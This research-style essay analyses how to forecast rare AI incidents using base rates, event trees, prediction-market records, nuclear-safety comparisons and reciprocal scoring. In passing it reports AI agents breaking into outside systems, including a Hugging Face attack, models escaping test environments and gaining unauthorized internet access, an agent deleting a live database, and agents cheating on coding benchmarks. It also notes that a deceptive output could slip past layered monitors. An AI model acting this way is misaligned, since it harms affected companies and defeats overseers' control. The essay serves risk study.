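A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that Laplace's rule ignores improvements in technology, which can make an event more likely every year. The effect can be large. Suppose the expected number of billion-dollar losses from AI agents was 0.01 in the first year and doubled each year after that. Over five years, the expected total is

0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.31.

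The chance of five years without a loss is e^(−0.31), or 73 percent, so a clean record would not be surprising. In the sixth year, the expected number of losses is 0.32, and the chance of at least one is 27 percent. Even a forecaster who knew the true average for the first five years, 0.062 a year, and applied it to the sixth would put the chance at only 6 percent.

Growth also makes old evidence less valuable. If exposure doubles every year, last year had half of next year's exposure, the year before had a quarter, and so on. Five past years add up to 31/32 of next year's exposure. Putting that into Sevilla and Erdil's formula raises the chance for next year from 17 to 51 percent. A longer clean record would barely lower this estimate, because all past years together add up to less than one year at next year's level.

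The 51 percent figure depends too heavily on the formula's high starting assumption to serve as a forecast of a billion-dollar loss, and Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the formula when there is good reason to expect a long wait. But the calculation shows that five years without such an incident is much weaker evidence of low risk when most of the use was recent.

The expected number of incidents is the amount of use multiplied by the failure rate per use, and use can rise while the failure rate falls. In Anthropic's simulated replication of one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. One simulation can't establish that the failure rate in ordinary use fell by the same proportion, but if it did, a roughly 2.7-fold increase in use would leave the expected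 number of incidents unchanged.

Longer tasks can raise the failure rate even if the agent behaves the same at every step. Bouke models a run as a series of attempts, each of which can end in success, a safe stop or an escape from the agent's limits. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of escape, and the agent never stops safely. With a limit of 10 attempts, 9 percent of runs end in an escape. With a limit of 100, 43 percent do. A rate measured on short tasks would therefore be far too low once customers gave the same agent longer ones.

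### Base rates and models of the mechanism

Because a base rate needs so many adjustments, a forecaster may want to drop it and work out how a disaster would happen instead. Laplace saw the appeal of reasoning from causes. He calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again, then added that the figure would be incomparably greater for someone who understood what governs days and seasons.

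For AI incidents, you could model the mechanism by multiplying the chances of the necessary steps. Suppose companies run a million long agent tasks a year. Suppose also that 1 task in 1,000 has an unintended path to outside systems, the agent attacks someone in 1 in 100 of those tasks, and 1 in 5 attacks succeeds. That gives an average of two break-ins a year. If 1 in 200 break-ins costs over a billion dollars, the expected number of such losses is 0.01 a year, so the chance of at least one in a year is about 1 percent.

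Such a model can respond to changes immediately. If the companies closed nine out of ten of the unintended paths, its estimate would fall to 0.1 percent, whereas a base rate might take decades to reflect the improvement. Experiments can also show which changes matter. Bouke describes a benchmark with impossible coding tasks, in which letting the agent abort a task reduced cheating from 54 to 9 percent.

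Small errors multiply in this method. If each of the four fractions in the example is three times too low, the true chance of a billion-dollar loss is 56 percent. If each is three times too high, it is about 0.01 percent. Using a cautious upper bound for every step doesn't help, because the caution compounds when the probabilities are combined. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives this warning about the rule of three.

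Researchers also lack the data to estimate the steps properly. Of the 102 safety evaluations that Bouke examined, 87 recorded whether agents broke rules or affected things outside their limits, but only 20 of those also counted safe stops as a separate outcome. None reported everything needed to estimate the whole process.

A base rate avoids some of these errors because it includes causes that nobody thought to model. Before July 2024, few people would have listed a security company's routine update among the likely causes of a billion-dollar loss. Base rates also make it harder to talk yourself into an extreme number. The estimates from the three classes above differ by a factor of about fourteen, but all of them make 1 in 10,000 look too low for the coming year, and a forecaster who says 50 percent would have to argue for very rapid growth.

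So it seems better to start a one-year forecast from a base rate, then use a model of how incidents happen to adjust it when something specific has changed. Comparing the two can also reveal errors in either. If a model implies 200 break-ins by AI agents each year and the public knows of only a handful, then either the model's inputs are too high or victims and developers are failing to detect or disclose nearly all of the break-ins.

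## How forecasts of AI incidents have turned out

People were publishing probabilities for AI incidents long before they had a usable base rate, and some of their deadlines have now passed. All six resolved questions below ended in no, which is too little evidence to tell whether the forecasts were right or should have been three times higher. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came sooner than most forecasters on one Metaculus question expected, but it is weaker evidence against their forecasts than it seems.

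### Six questions, six noes

Two Metaculus users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* about a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack. The final forecast was 0.5 percent, which Metaculus rounds to 1 percent in its summary of the result. They also asked, in *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property*, about a theft by AI cyberattack. Two and a half months before the deadline, the median forecast was 5 percent and the mean was 10.1 percent, so some forecasters gave probabilities much higher than the median. Manifold's copy of the theft question resolved no.

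Two other questions also ran from May 2023 to the end of 2024. Metaculus' *Will a major attack on voting systems in a G20 country* (2023) ended at 0.1 percent, and its *Will a politician claim they lost a major election due to a "deepfake"* (2023) ended at 1 percent. The most recent outcome is for a question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed. In *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people put the chance of such an attack on a G20 country's infrastructure in the first half of 2026 at 4 percent.

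The table adds the December 2024 question about a break-in by an AI system.

| Event and deadline | Last known forecast | Average while open | Forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure disaster, before 2025 | 0.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 84 | No |
| Attack on voting systems, before 2025 | 0.1 percent | 7.0 percent | 75 | No |
| Politician blames a deepfake, before 2025 | 1 percent | 65 percent | 187 | No |
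| Theft of intellectual property, before 2025 | 5 percent | – | 63 | No (Manifold's copy) |
| Reported break-in by an AI system, before 2025 | 5 percent | 5 percent | 29 | No |
| State-backed AI cyberattack, before July 2026 | 4 percent | – | 67 | No |

If the last known forecasts were right and the questions were independent, all six would resolve no 85 percent of the time. If every true probability was three times as high, that would still happen 61 percent of the time. Six noes are thus only 1.4 times as likely under the forecasts as under the tripled probabilities. They would be slightly more likely still, by a factor of 1.1, if the true probabilities were a third of the forecasts. Raising the factor of 1.4 to 20 would take about 54 similar questions in total, all resolving no.

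The set provides even less evidence about AI systems acting on their own, because only the December 2024 question required that. RAND's question excluded it by requiring a state-backed attacker. Its other rules were fairly easy to meet. AI-written phishing messages could be enough AI involvement, and a two-hour outage could be enough disruption.

### Final forecasts make the record look better

Most of the last known forecasts were also easy to make. By late December 2024, a forecaster only had to predict that nothing would happen in the few days left.

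Metaculus averages its Baseline score over the time a question is open, so the score shows roughly what the crowd thought along the way. Reversing the formula given earlier, a score S after a no corresponds to a constant probability of

1 − 2^(S/100 − 1).

Metaculus gave the crowd a score of 95.1 on the infrastructure question, which corresponds to a constant forecast of 3.3 percent, nearly seven times the final figure. The crowd's score of 89.6 on the voting systems question corresponds to a constant forecast of 7.0 percent, seventy times the final figure.

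The deepfake question shows how much this can matter. The crowd's final forecast was 1 percent and the event didn't happen, but its score was −51.7, as low as if it had forecast 65 percent throughout. The crowd, the largest in the table, must have considered the event likely for much of the time. The question supports the accuracy of small probabilities only if we count the final forecast, because the average forecast was too high and wasn't a small probability.

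If we leave out the deepfake question and use averages where they exist, the other five "no" outcomes were 1.7 times as likely under the forecasts as under probabilities three times as high. That is still very weak evidence for the forecasts.

### Manifold's markets on 2025

The Manifold market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* has a separate option for each deadline. In July 2025, traders put the chance of such an incident "in 2025 or earlier" at 15 percent. By October, their estimate had fallen to 8 percent, about what one would expect from a constant risk with less of the year left.

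But an 8 percent chance over roughly ten weeks is equivalent to about a one-in-three chance over a year, while the prices for 2025 and 2026 together implied only an 18 percent chance for all of 2026. Either traders overpriced the expiring option, or they thought the market's creator might still decide that an earlier incident qualified. If the 2025 option resolved no, adding it to the six questions at 8 percent would raise the ratio from 1.4 to 1.7.

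The rules also make this an imperfect test of autonomous failure, because a disaster counts even if a person told the AI to cause it, as long as that person did not plan or control the details.

Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* covered more kinds of incident, but none of the open options was priced below 33 percent in May 2025. The price of a serious incident caused by a "misaligned" agent, one pursuing goals its users and developers did not intend, rose from 38 percent in April to 47 percent in May. The market's creator promised to require unambiguous proof that the AI had acted maliciously and intentionally. One commenter replied that nothing would meet that standard, and that the outcome would reveal more about the person resolving the question than about AI.

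In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database. The market counted important data loss as a cybersecurity incident, but it would be hard to prove that the agent meant harm. If the option for cybersecurity incidents caused by misaligned agents, priced at 46 percent in May, resolved no, that would therefore be poor evidence that agents had behaved well.

### The break-in that came early

Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated environment?* (2025) asked for a date instead of a probability. In July 2025, the median answer of 14 forecasters was 10 July 2028. By November, there were 16 forecasters and the median was 20 November 2028, with a 25% chance of a date before April 2027 and a 50% chance of one between April 2027 and January 2031. The Hugging Face attack began on 11 July 2026, more than two years before the November median.

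The forecasters may have been too slow. Both medians were about three years away when the crowd gave them, so the expected date moved back over those four months, and the crowd did not come to think a break-in was getting closer.

The other reading is that even when a forecast is right, one event in four comes before the forecast's first quartile. A constant rate with a median wait of three years roughly fits the November quartiles and gives a 14 percent chance of a break-in by 11 July 2026. Spreading the first 25 percent of the probability evenly over the months to April 2027 gives 12 percent. Under either estimate, a break-in by 11 July is a mild surprise.

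The date only weakly favours a faster forecast. It is 1.7 times as likely under a forecast of break-ins at twice the crowd's rate, with a median in spring 2027, as under the crowd's own forecast. Even for the constant rate that fits the date best, chosen after the event, the ratio is at most 2.8.

All this assumes that the Hugging Face attack is the event that counts. The plain wording of the question could also cover the earliest of Anthropic's known break-ins, from January 2026. If it does, the event came in the first 4 percent of the November forecast, and the best-fitting rival gains about 10 to 1. The wording might even cover an escape that reaches no other company. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's unreleased model had also escaped from isolated test environments in other tests, and Anthropic's Mythos had gained unauthorized internet access. A judge could instead exclude the Hugging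 Face attack, for example because OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task.

The forecasts for a reported break-in before 2033 look much better. Metaculus showed 91 percent in September 2024 and 95 percent a month later. Assuming a constant risk over time, those figures imply median dates of about February 2027 and September 2026, close to when the attack happened. But the forecasters didn't give those dates, and a forecaster could have said 95 percent while expecting no break-in until 2031.

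The attack seems likely to qualify for this question too, because Manifold's copy explains "independently" as "without human guidance", and nobody had directed the agents at Hugging Face. But a yes would be weak evidence for 95 percent, since it would favour that figure over 80 percent by only 1.2 to 1.

The reports that came out around the time of the attack are better evidence that the timing forecast was too slow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported within weeks that their models had broken into real systems, whereas the crowd's constant rate implies break-ins about four years apart on average. The reports aren't independent, but they suggest that the risk rose sharply once models became capable enough, and that the forecasters expected this to happen later. That is a plausible criticism of sixteen people on one question, but it doesn't show a general bias.

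### Are AI forecasters too slow in general?

There is some evidence that experts and superforecasters underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* cites the institute's 2025 finding that both groups had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. It also describes the 2026 panel's median forecasts as low, although a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent accuracy on a hard coding benchmark by 2030. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer.

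A different group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had some AI experience and expected rapid progress.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62 percent | 82 percent |
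| Computer use (OSWorld) | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2 percent | About 0.6 percent |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by almost half and predicted about three times the actual level of public concern. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was also too low on revenue but somewhat too high on benchmarks. The largest benchmark error was on hacking, the skill most relevant to break-ins. Epoch AI thinks many people failed to extrapolate the existing trend and assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

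Forecasts of AI incidents aren't necessarily too low just because forecasts of benchmark scores were. A benchmark score depends mainly on what a model can do, and researchers can measure it again with every new model. An incident also requires someone to give the model access, the model to take a harmful action, the safeguards to fail, and someone to find out. The Hugging Face attack happened when it did partly because OpenAI was running a hacking test that month with reduced safeguards.

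Suppose that some kind of incident has a 5 percent chance each year once models are capable of it. A forecaster expects capable models at the start of 2028, but they arrive at the start of 2026. The forecaster would put the chance of an incident before 2033 at 23 percent when it is actually 30 percent, and the chance of one in 2026 at zero when it is actually 5 percent.

So underestimating AI progress can make a short-term forecast badly wrong if lack of capability is the main obstacle to the event. It may have been the main obstacle to break-ins in 2025. That seems less true of a billion-dollar loss now, because agents have already shown they can break into companies. A forecaster who gives such a loss a 3 percent chance could be wrong about safeguards, how companies use agents, or the size of losses, and benchmark forecasts provide almost no evidence on any of these.

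Even in surveys about AI risk, the questions are often about capability. Epoch AI describes half of its survey as covering real-world impacts such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But for the risk questions, respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be, which it could do without an incident. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

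### Which questions people write and remember

People can only forecast incidents that someone has thought of. In June 2026, a Metaculus page listed 24 AI questions, mostly about benchmarks, chips, business and policy. Only three were about harm. Two concerned global catastrophes, and the third asked whether a robot or AI would injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The third had resolved no, so its rules must have been narrower than its title. The page had no questions about agents breaking into outside systems a month before the Hugging Face attack, though Metaculus had some elsewhere.

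Platforms also filter what users propose. Metaculus held the question *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system* for review under rules that prioritised questions with more upvotes and by default rejected those with many downvotes. These rules probably favour incidents people already find interesting over dull ones that might be more likely.

People then write follow-up questions, but only about surprises that happened. For example, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"* is about whether the agents in the Hugging Face attack stole any OpenAI model weights, the files that make up a trained model. It stood at 7 percent with 14 forecasters.

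The length of a question creates another bias. A question with a distant deadline can resolve yes at any time, but normally resolves no only when the deadline passes. Suppose a platform opens 100 ten-year questions, each correctly forecast at 30 percent, and the risk stays constant over the ten years. After two years, about seven have resolved yes and none has resolved no, so the event happened in every resolved question even though the forecasts were right. Short questions about rare events have the opposite problem, because a small set like the six above will usually all resolve no.

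When a forecasting platform closes, its long-running questions can go unscored. The RAND Forecasting Initiative published 409 questions but scored only 298. Some of the other 111 were presumably still open when it shut down.

Many of the most worrying forecasts have deadlines years away. The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* had a median forecast of 75 percent in January 2025 for an event that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By October the median had reached 80 percent, equivalent to about 23 percent a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, to an AI-driven event by the end of 2050 that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Those forecasts are equivalent to only about 4 and 5 percent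 a year. The definitions differ, so the Metaculus and Institute forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but the six resolved questions can't settle a gap this large.

People also remember forecasts selectively. After the Hugging Face attack, IST titled its commentary *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* said such an event had been "obviously about to happen". An article in Fortune (2026) called the same event "extraordinary". Before the attack, forecasters thought a break-in before 2033 very likely, but in November 2025 they gave less than a one-in-four chance of one before April 2027. By mid-2026, someone who had followed the models' progress in hacking may have had good reason to expect one soon. To count that as foresight, we would need a date or probability the person gave before the attack, along with their other warnings,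 including those that did not come true.

Few people now mention the deepfake question, on which 187 forecasters overestimated the risk. If the public remembers only the break-in, it will conclude that forecasters always underestimate AI incidents.

The end of 2026 will provide a somewhat better test, because two open questions had higher probabilities. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, with its $100 million threshold, was at 25 percent in May, and its *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* was at 21 percent in April, with only seven traders. If both resolve no and nobody confirms a theft of OpenAI's weights, the three outcomes will favour the forecasts over probabilities three times as high by about 7.5 to 1, assuming the outcomes are independent. That would be much stronger evidence than the six earlier noes provided. However, one large incident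 could resolve both Manifold questions yes, so together they may provide little more evidence than one question would.

Numerical questions could provide more information. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the forecaster Chris Adams considers midrange numerical forecasts more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events. For example, a platform could ask how many AI-agent break-ins companies will disclose in 2027. If one forecaster expects two and another expects six, a count of five favours the second forecaster by about 4.5 to 1, whereas a yes to whether companies will disclose any break-ins favours the second by only 1.15 to 1.

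## Judging a small probability before the outcome is known

A company that has to decide on a safeguard this year can't wait for a few hundred incident questions to resolve. But it can look for mistakes in a 3 percent forecast by comparing it with the forecaster's other numbers, the steps that would lead to the event, near misses, and other good forecasters' estimates. These checks are better at finding errors than at showing that a forecast is right.

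### Forecasts for several deadlines

The easiest check is to ask the same person about a longer period. If an incident has a 3 percent chance every year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 percent. Suppose an adviser says 3 percent for the coming year but only 5 percent for the coming decade. Each of the last nine years would then have a risk of about 0.23 percent, a thirteenth of the first year's risk. A dangerous product that its maker will soon withdraw could explain the drop, but it is more likely that the adviser picked two numbers that both sounded small.

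Some markets allow the same check because they price several deadlines at once. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, discussed earlier, has deadlines from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030. The prices imply a hazard rate for each year, which is the chance that the event happens in that year if it has not happened before. If F is the price for one deadline and G the price for the deadline a year later, the hazard rate is

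(G − F) / (1 − F).

On 30 October 2025, traders put the chance of an incident at 25 percent by the end of 2026 and 45 percent by the end of 2027. The implied chance of an incident in 2027, if none had happened by the end of 2026, was therefore 20/75, or about 27 percent.

| Year | Price on 22 July 2025 | Hazard rate | Price on 30 October 2025 | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (rest of year) | 15 percent | 15 percent | 8 percent | 8 percent |
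| 2026 | 34 percent | 22 percent | 25 percent | 18 percent |
| 2027 | 45 percent | 17 percent | 45 percent | 27 percent |
| 2028 | 53 percent | 15 percent | 54 percent | 16 percent |
| 2029 | 55 percent | 4 percent | 62 percent | 17 percent |
| 2030 | 71 percent | 36 percent | 71 percent | 24 percent |

The 8 percent for 2025 covers only 62 days. Taken literally, the October prices therefore imply that the yearly risk would halve in January, jump in 2027, drop by two-fifths in 2028 and climb again in 2030. Rounding prices to whole percentages can shift the later hazard rates by only about 2 percentage points, so it doesn't explain the pattern.

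A trader could defend parts of this pattern. Companies might give agents much more access in 2027, and better safeguards might follow in 2028. Hazard rates can also fall because forecasters expect to learn. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is either 35 or 5 percent, and considers the two equally likely, should give 20 percent for the first year, 17 percent for the second if the first is quiet, and 15 percent for the third if the first two are quiet, because each quiet year makes the lower rate more likely. But this produces a gradual decline with no peak in 2027. The July prices are even harder to explain, because they imply a risk of 4 percent in 2029 and 36 percent in 2030.

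A more likely explanation is that hardly anyone was trading. Manifold listed 70 traders in July and 71 in October. With so few traders, someone can move the price for one year without anybody adjusting the others. Traders have a sure profit only if yes costs less for a later deadline than for an earlier one. If yes cost 54 cents for 2028 and 50 cents for 2029, a trader could buy no for 2028 and yes for 2029, pay 96 cents in total and collect at least a dollar. Odd hazard rates alone don't create a sure profit, so they can last.

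The resolution rules complicate the check. The market's creator will void a year's option if that year had borderline incidents but no clear one. If traders get their stakes back in that case, a price of 25 percent could mean a 20 percent chance of yes, a 20 percent chance of a void and a 60 percent chance of no.

Prices should also fall as a deadline approaches. If the risk is constant and the price is p with D days left, then with d days left it should be

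1 − (1 − p)^(d/D).

For the 2025 option, that means the price should have fallen from 15 percent on 22 July to about 6 percent on 30 October. The actual price was 2 points higher, which is unremarkable in a market this quiet. The prices and trading volume on Manifold had been the same on 12 July, so the 15 percent price was already at least ten days old by 22 July.

If a contract on an incident happening by the end of the year stays at 3 cents all year, the yearly risk it implies rises from 3 percent in January to 31 percent with a month to go, because the same 3 percent chance then covers only one month. Either traders have become much more worried, or nobody finds it worthwhile to sell.

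The main objection to all such checks is that consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A forecaster who gives 0.1 percent for every year passes them, and so does one who gives 30 percent.

### Breaking the event into steps

Nuclear engineers can't learn much from a single plant's accident record, because most plants have never had an accident, so since the 1970s they have used event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and splits at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Every path ends either safely or with damage to the reactor core.

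Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail 1 time in 1,000, and its staff fail to restore power in time in 1 case out of 5. That path has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 per year, or once in 100,000 years. The plant's total risk of damage is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that end in damage. The four-step calculation given earlier for a billion-dollar loss from AI agents is one path of such a tree.

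Reactors have run long enough for researchers to compare these predictions with real accidents. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors up to the end of 2012, over 15,247 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), collected the predictions for operating US plants.

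| Basis of the estimate | Core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Makers' models of three reactor designs, from Raju | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Models of operating US plants, from Siu and colleagues | 0.4 to 10, median about 5 |
| US record of one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, from Siu and colleagues | About 30 (90 percent interval 1 to 80) |
| World record, from Raju | 52 |

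The world's reactors have had accidents roughly 700 to 5,000 times as often as the makers predict for these designs. Raju finds that the record still conflicts with the predictions if the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one accident, or if safety has improved exponentially over time. But two of the three designs had not started running by 2012. The record shows that older reactors were far more dangerous than the makers predict new ones will be, which is weaker evidence against those predictions than the size of the gap suggests.

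The models of operating US plants are a fairer test. Their median accident rate is about a tenth of the world rate, but Siu and colleagues object that the world rate combines very different plants as if they were interchangeable and doesn't account for improvements made after accidents. The models fit the US record better. At their median rate, there would be a 17 percent chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, so the single US accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, is weak evidence against them.

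Estimates based on the actual record also vary. Siu and colleagues list published estimates from 10 to 200 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. The analysts counted between 3 and 11 accidents, and some looked only at certain types of reactor. AI incident counts also depend on which incidents and systems analysts include.

Event trees tend to understate the risk when several safeguards fail for the same reason. Raju recounts that in 1966 General Electric put the yearly chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million, because each of three subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. If a flood that disables all three comes once in 10,000 years, the true risk is about a hundred times higher. Fukushima had 13 backup generators. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of failing in a year, exactly 12 would fail about once in 100 billion years, yet the tsunami disabled 12 at once.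 An AI developer that multiplies the failure rates of a filter, a monitoring model and a human reviewer could make the same mistake if one convincing lie gets past all three.

Even so, a tree breaks one untestable probability into several that people can test. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates assumed for individual reactor components have generally agreed with operating experience. Similarly, a developer can run thousands of trials to measure how often its monitor misses a forbidden action.

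Trees are also useful for comparing safeguards. A tree can correctly show that a safeguard halves the risk even if its risk estimates with and without the safeguard are both ten times too low. But you couldn't use those estimates to decide whether the safeguard is worth $1 million, because that depends on the total risk.

### Near misses and commoner events

In 1979 the NRC began applying its event trees to real near misses, which it calls accident precursors. Analysts reviewed about 19,400 plant reports for 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). For each one, they took the failures that had happened as given and used the tree to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. From these chances, they estimated 230 severe core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years.

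The same method gave 16 for 1980 and 1981. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, extra protection and failures that were less likely to set off others. The analysts later changed their methods so often that Sattison advises against reading a trend into the full series. At the 1970s rate, US plants would have had about two core-damage accidents in the next 1,000 reactor-years. They had none, which could mean either that the plants became safer or that the original estimate was too high.

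Analysts could do the same for AI. Suppose developers report 40 cases in a year in which an agent tried to break into an outside system. In 30 of them, the remaining safeguards left a 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion-dollar loss. In nine the chance was 1 in 1,000, and in one it was 1 in 100. The expected number of such losses is 0.003 + 0.009 + 0.010 = 0.022, or about a 2.2 percent chance for a year like that one. The most serious case contributes almost half of this, so if a developer did not report it, the estimate would drop to 1.2 percent.

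Near misses are much harder to hide in the nuclear industry than in AI. US law requires nuclear plants to report them, NRC inspectors work on site, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". AI developers have disclosed many of their near misses voluntarily, so a similar sum for AI would probably leave out some of the worst.

Questions about more common events can also test forecasters. Besides asking about a billion-dollar loss, a platform could ask whether a given company will disclose a break-in by an AI agent this quarter, or whether any agent will cause a loss of $1 million. By the normal approximation used earlier, it takes about 25 independent questions to tell a 30 percent probability from a 10 percent one, and about 330 to tell 3 percent from 1 percent. Identifying a skilled forecaster takes around 100 different questions, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting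 Proficiency Test*, because some people do well on a shorter list by luck.

This approach assumes that skill on common events carries over to rare ones. Someone might predict the number of break-ins perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how many of them cost a billion dollars. Asking about several sizes of loss reduces how far the forecaster has to extrapolate. Suppose a forecaster with a good record expects 10 incidents next year that cost at least $1 million, 2 that cost at least $10 million and 0.4 that cost at least $100 million. Each tenfold increase in size makes incidents five times rarer. If that pattern continued, the expected number that cost at least $1 billion would be 0.08, and the chance of at least one would be 7.7 percent. A forecaster who says 3 percent must think that incidents of at least $1 billion are about 13 times rarer than those of at least $100 million.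 The forecaster may have good reasons for this, such as a limit on how much any one agent can reach, but should be able to name them.

### Predicting other forecasters

For some questions, there will never be enough outcomes to judge forecasters by, even counting more common events. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. An organiser divides people with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to try to find the true answer, their best guess about its median is their own best guess about that answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people can settle on without talking to each other.

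People rewarded for giving the same answer can agree on one without careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they give the same number of pandemic deaths for the next century. They could all say 0, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work. If each expects the others to give one of these answers, nobody gains by giving a different one. The careful answer is the only stable one if everybody knows that one of the three always works carefully, the prize is worth the effort, and careful people expect each other to reach the same result.

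Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method could fail: forecasters may expect the other team to be biased, ignore information that only they have, avoid hard work, or make deals with friends on the other side. They propose large teams to address the problem of private information. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that the whole team misses it. That calculation assumes they search independently, which is doubtful for people who read the same news.

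The main experiment asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about the near future, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. One group competed for prizes under the Brier score, another competed for prizes for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no reward for accuracy. On a standardised measure of error where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the control group. Rewarding people for predicting the panel therefore worked about as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcome. When the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast instead of its midpoint, the Brier group did slightly better than the panel group, at −0.61 against −0.51. None of the ten questions asked for the probability of a rare event, so the experiment doesn't show that the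 method works near 3 percent.

A second study shows that two teams can work separately, agree closely and still share a large error. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. They ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement). But their combined median forecast for total US COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September.

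The method can also reward people for keeping an error they have noticed. In the paper's model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. If α is the weight they put on the truth and π the weight they put on the prize, their best forecast is

(α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

Suppose a forecaster believes an AI incident has a 5 percent chance, expects the others to say 1 percent, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. She should report 2 percent. If many people privately believe 5 percent but think 1 percent sounds more respectable, the published median will be too low. Such misreporting may not be common in practice. Of 19 participants who answered a survey after the second study, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15 percent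 on average.

The paper bases prizes on squared distance, which, like the Brier score, barely distinguishes 1 percent from 3 percent. For rare events, an organiser who cares about that difference should compare the logarithms of the odds instead.

### When experts and superforecasters disagree

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for risks to humanity's survival, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly if at all. Good forecasters can differ widely on such risks. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent, about eight times as high. The two groups still disagreed after talking and competing for prizes, although the organisers had expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill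 to lead to agreement, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains.

To find out why, the organisers then brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points. The participants looked for short-term questions whose answers would change their minds, but the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point.

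The sceptics and the worried group agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about how soon a disaster could happen and what counts as one. Similarly, two people who give 0.5 and 5 percent for an AI incident next year may agree about the danger but disagree about the timing. Asking both of them about several deadlines would show whether this is so.

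The experts' better forecasts on AI benchmarks are a reason to trust them more on the speed of AI progress, but not necessarily on the chance of a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on all the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

Keeping only the most accurate short-term forecasters would therefore not have brought the long-term estimates much closer together. Short-term skill may still help in judging rare events, because nobody knows which long-term estimates are right.

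More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts put it at 9 percent. If he has affirmed it, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he has not, it would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

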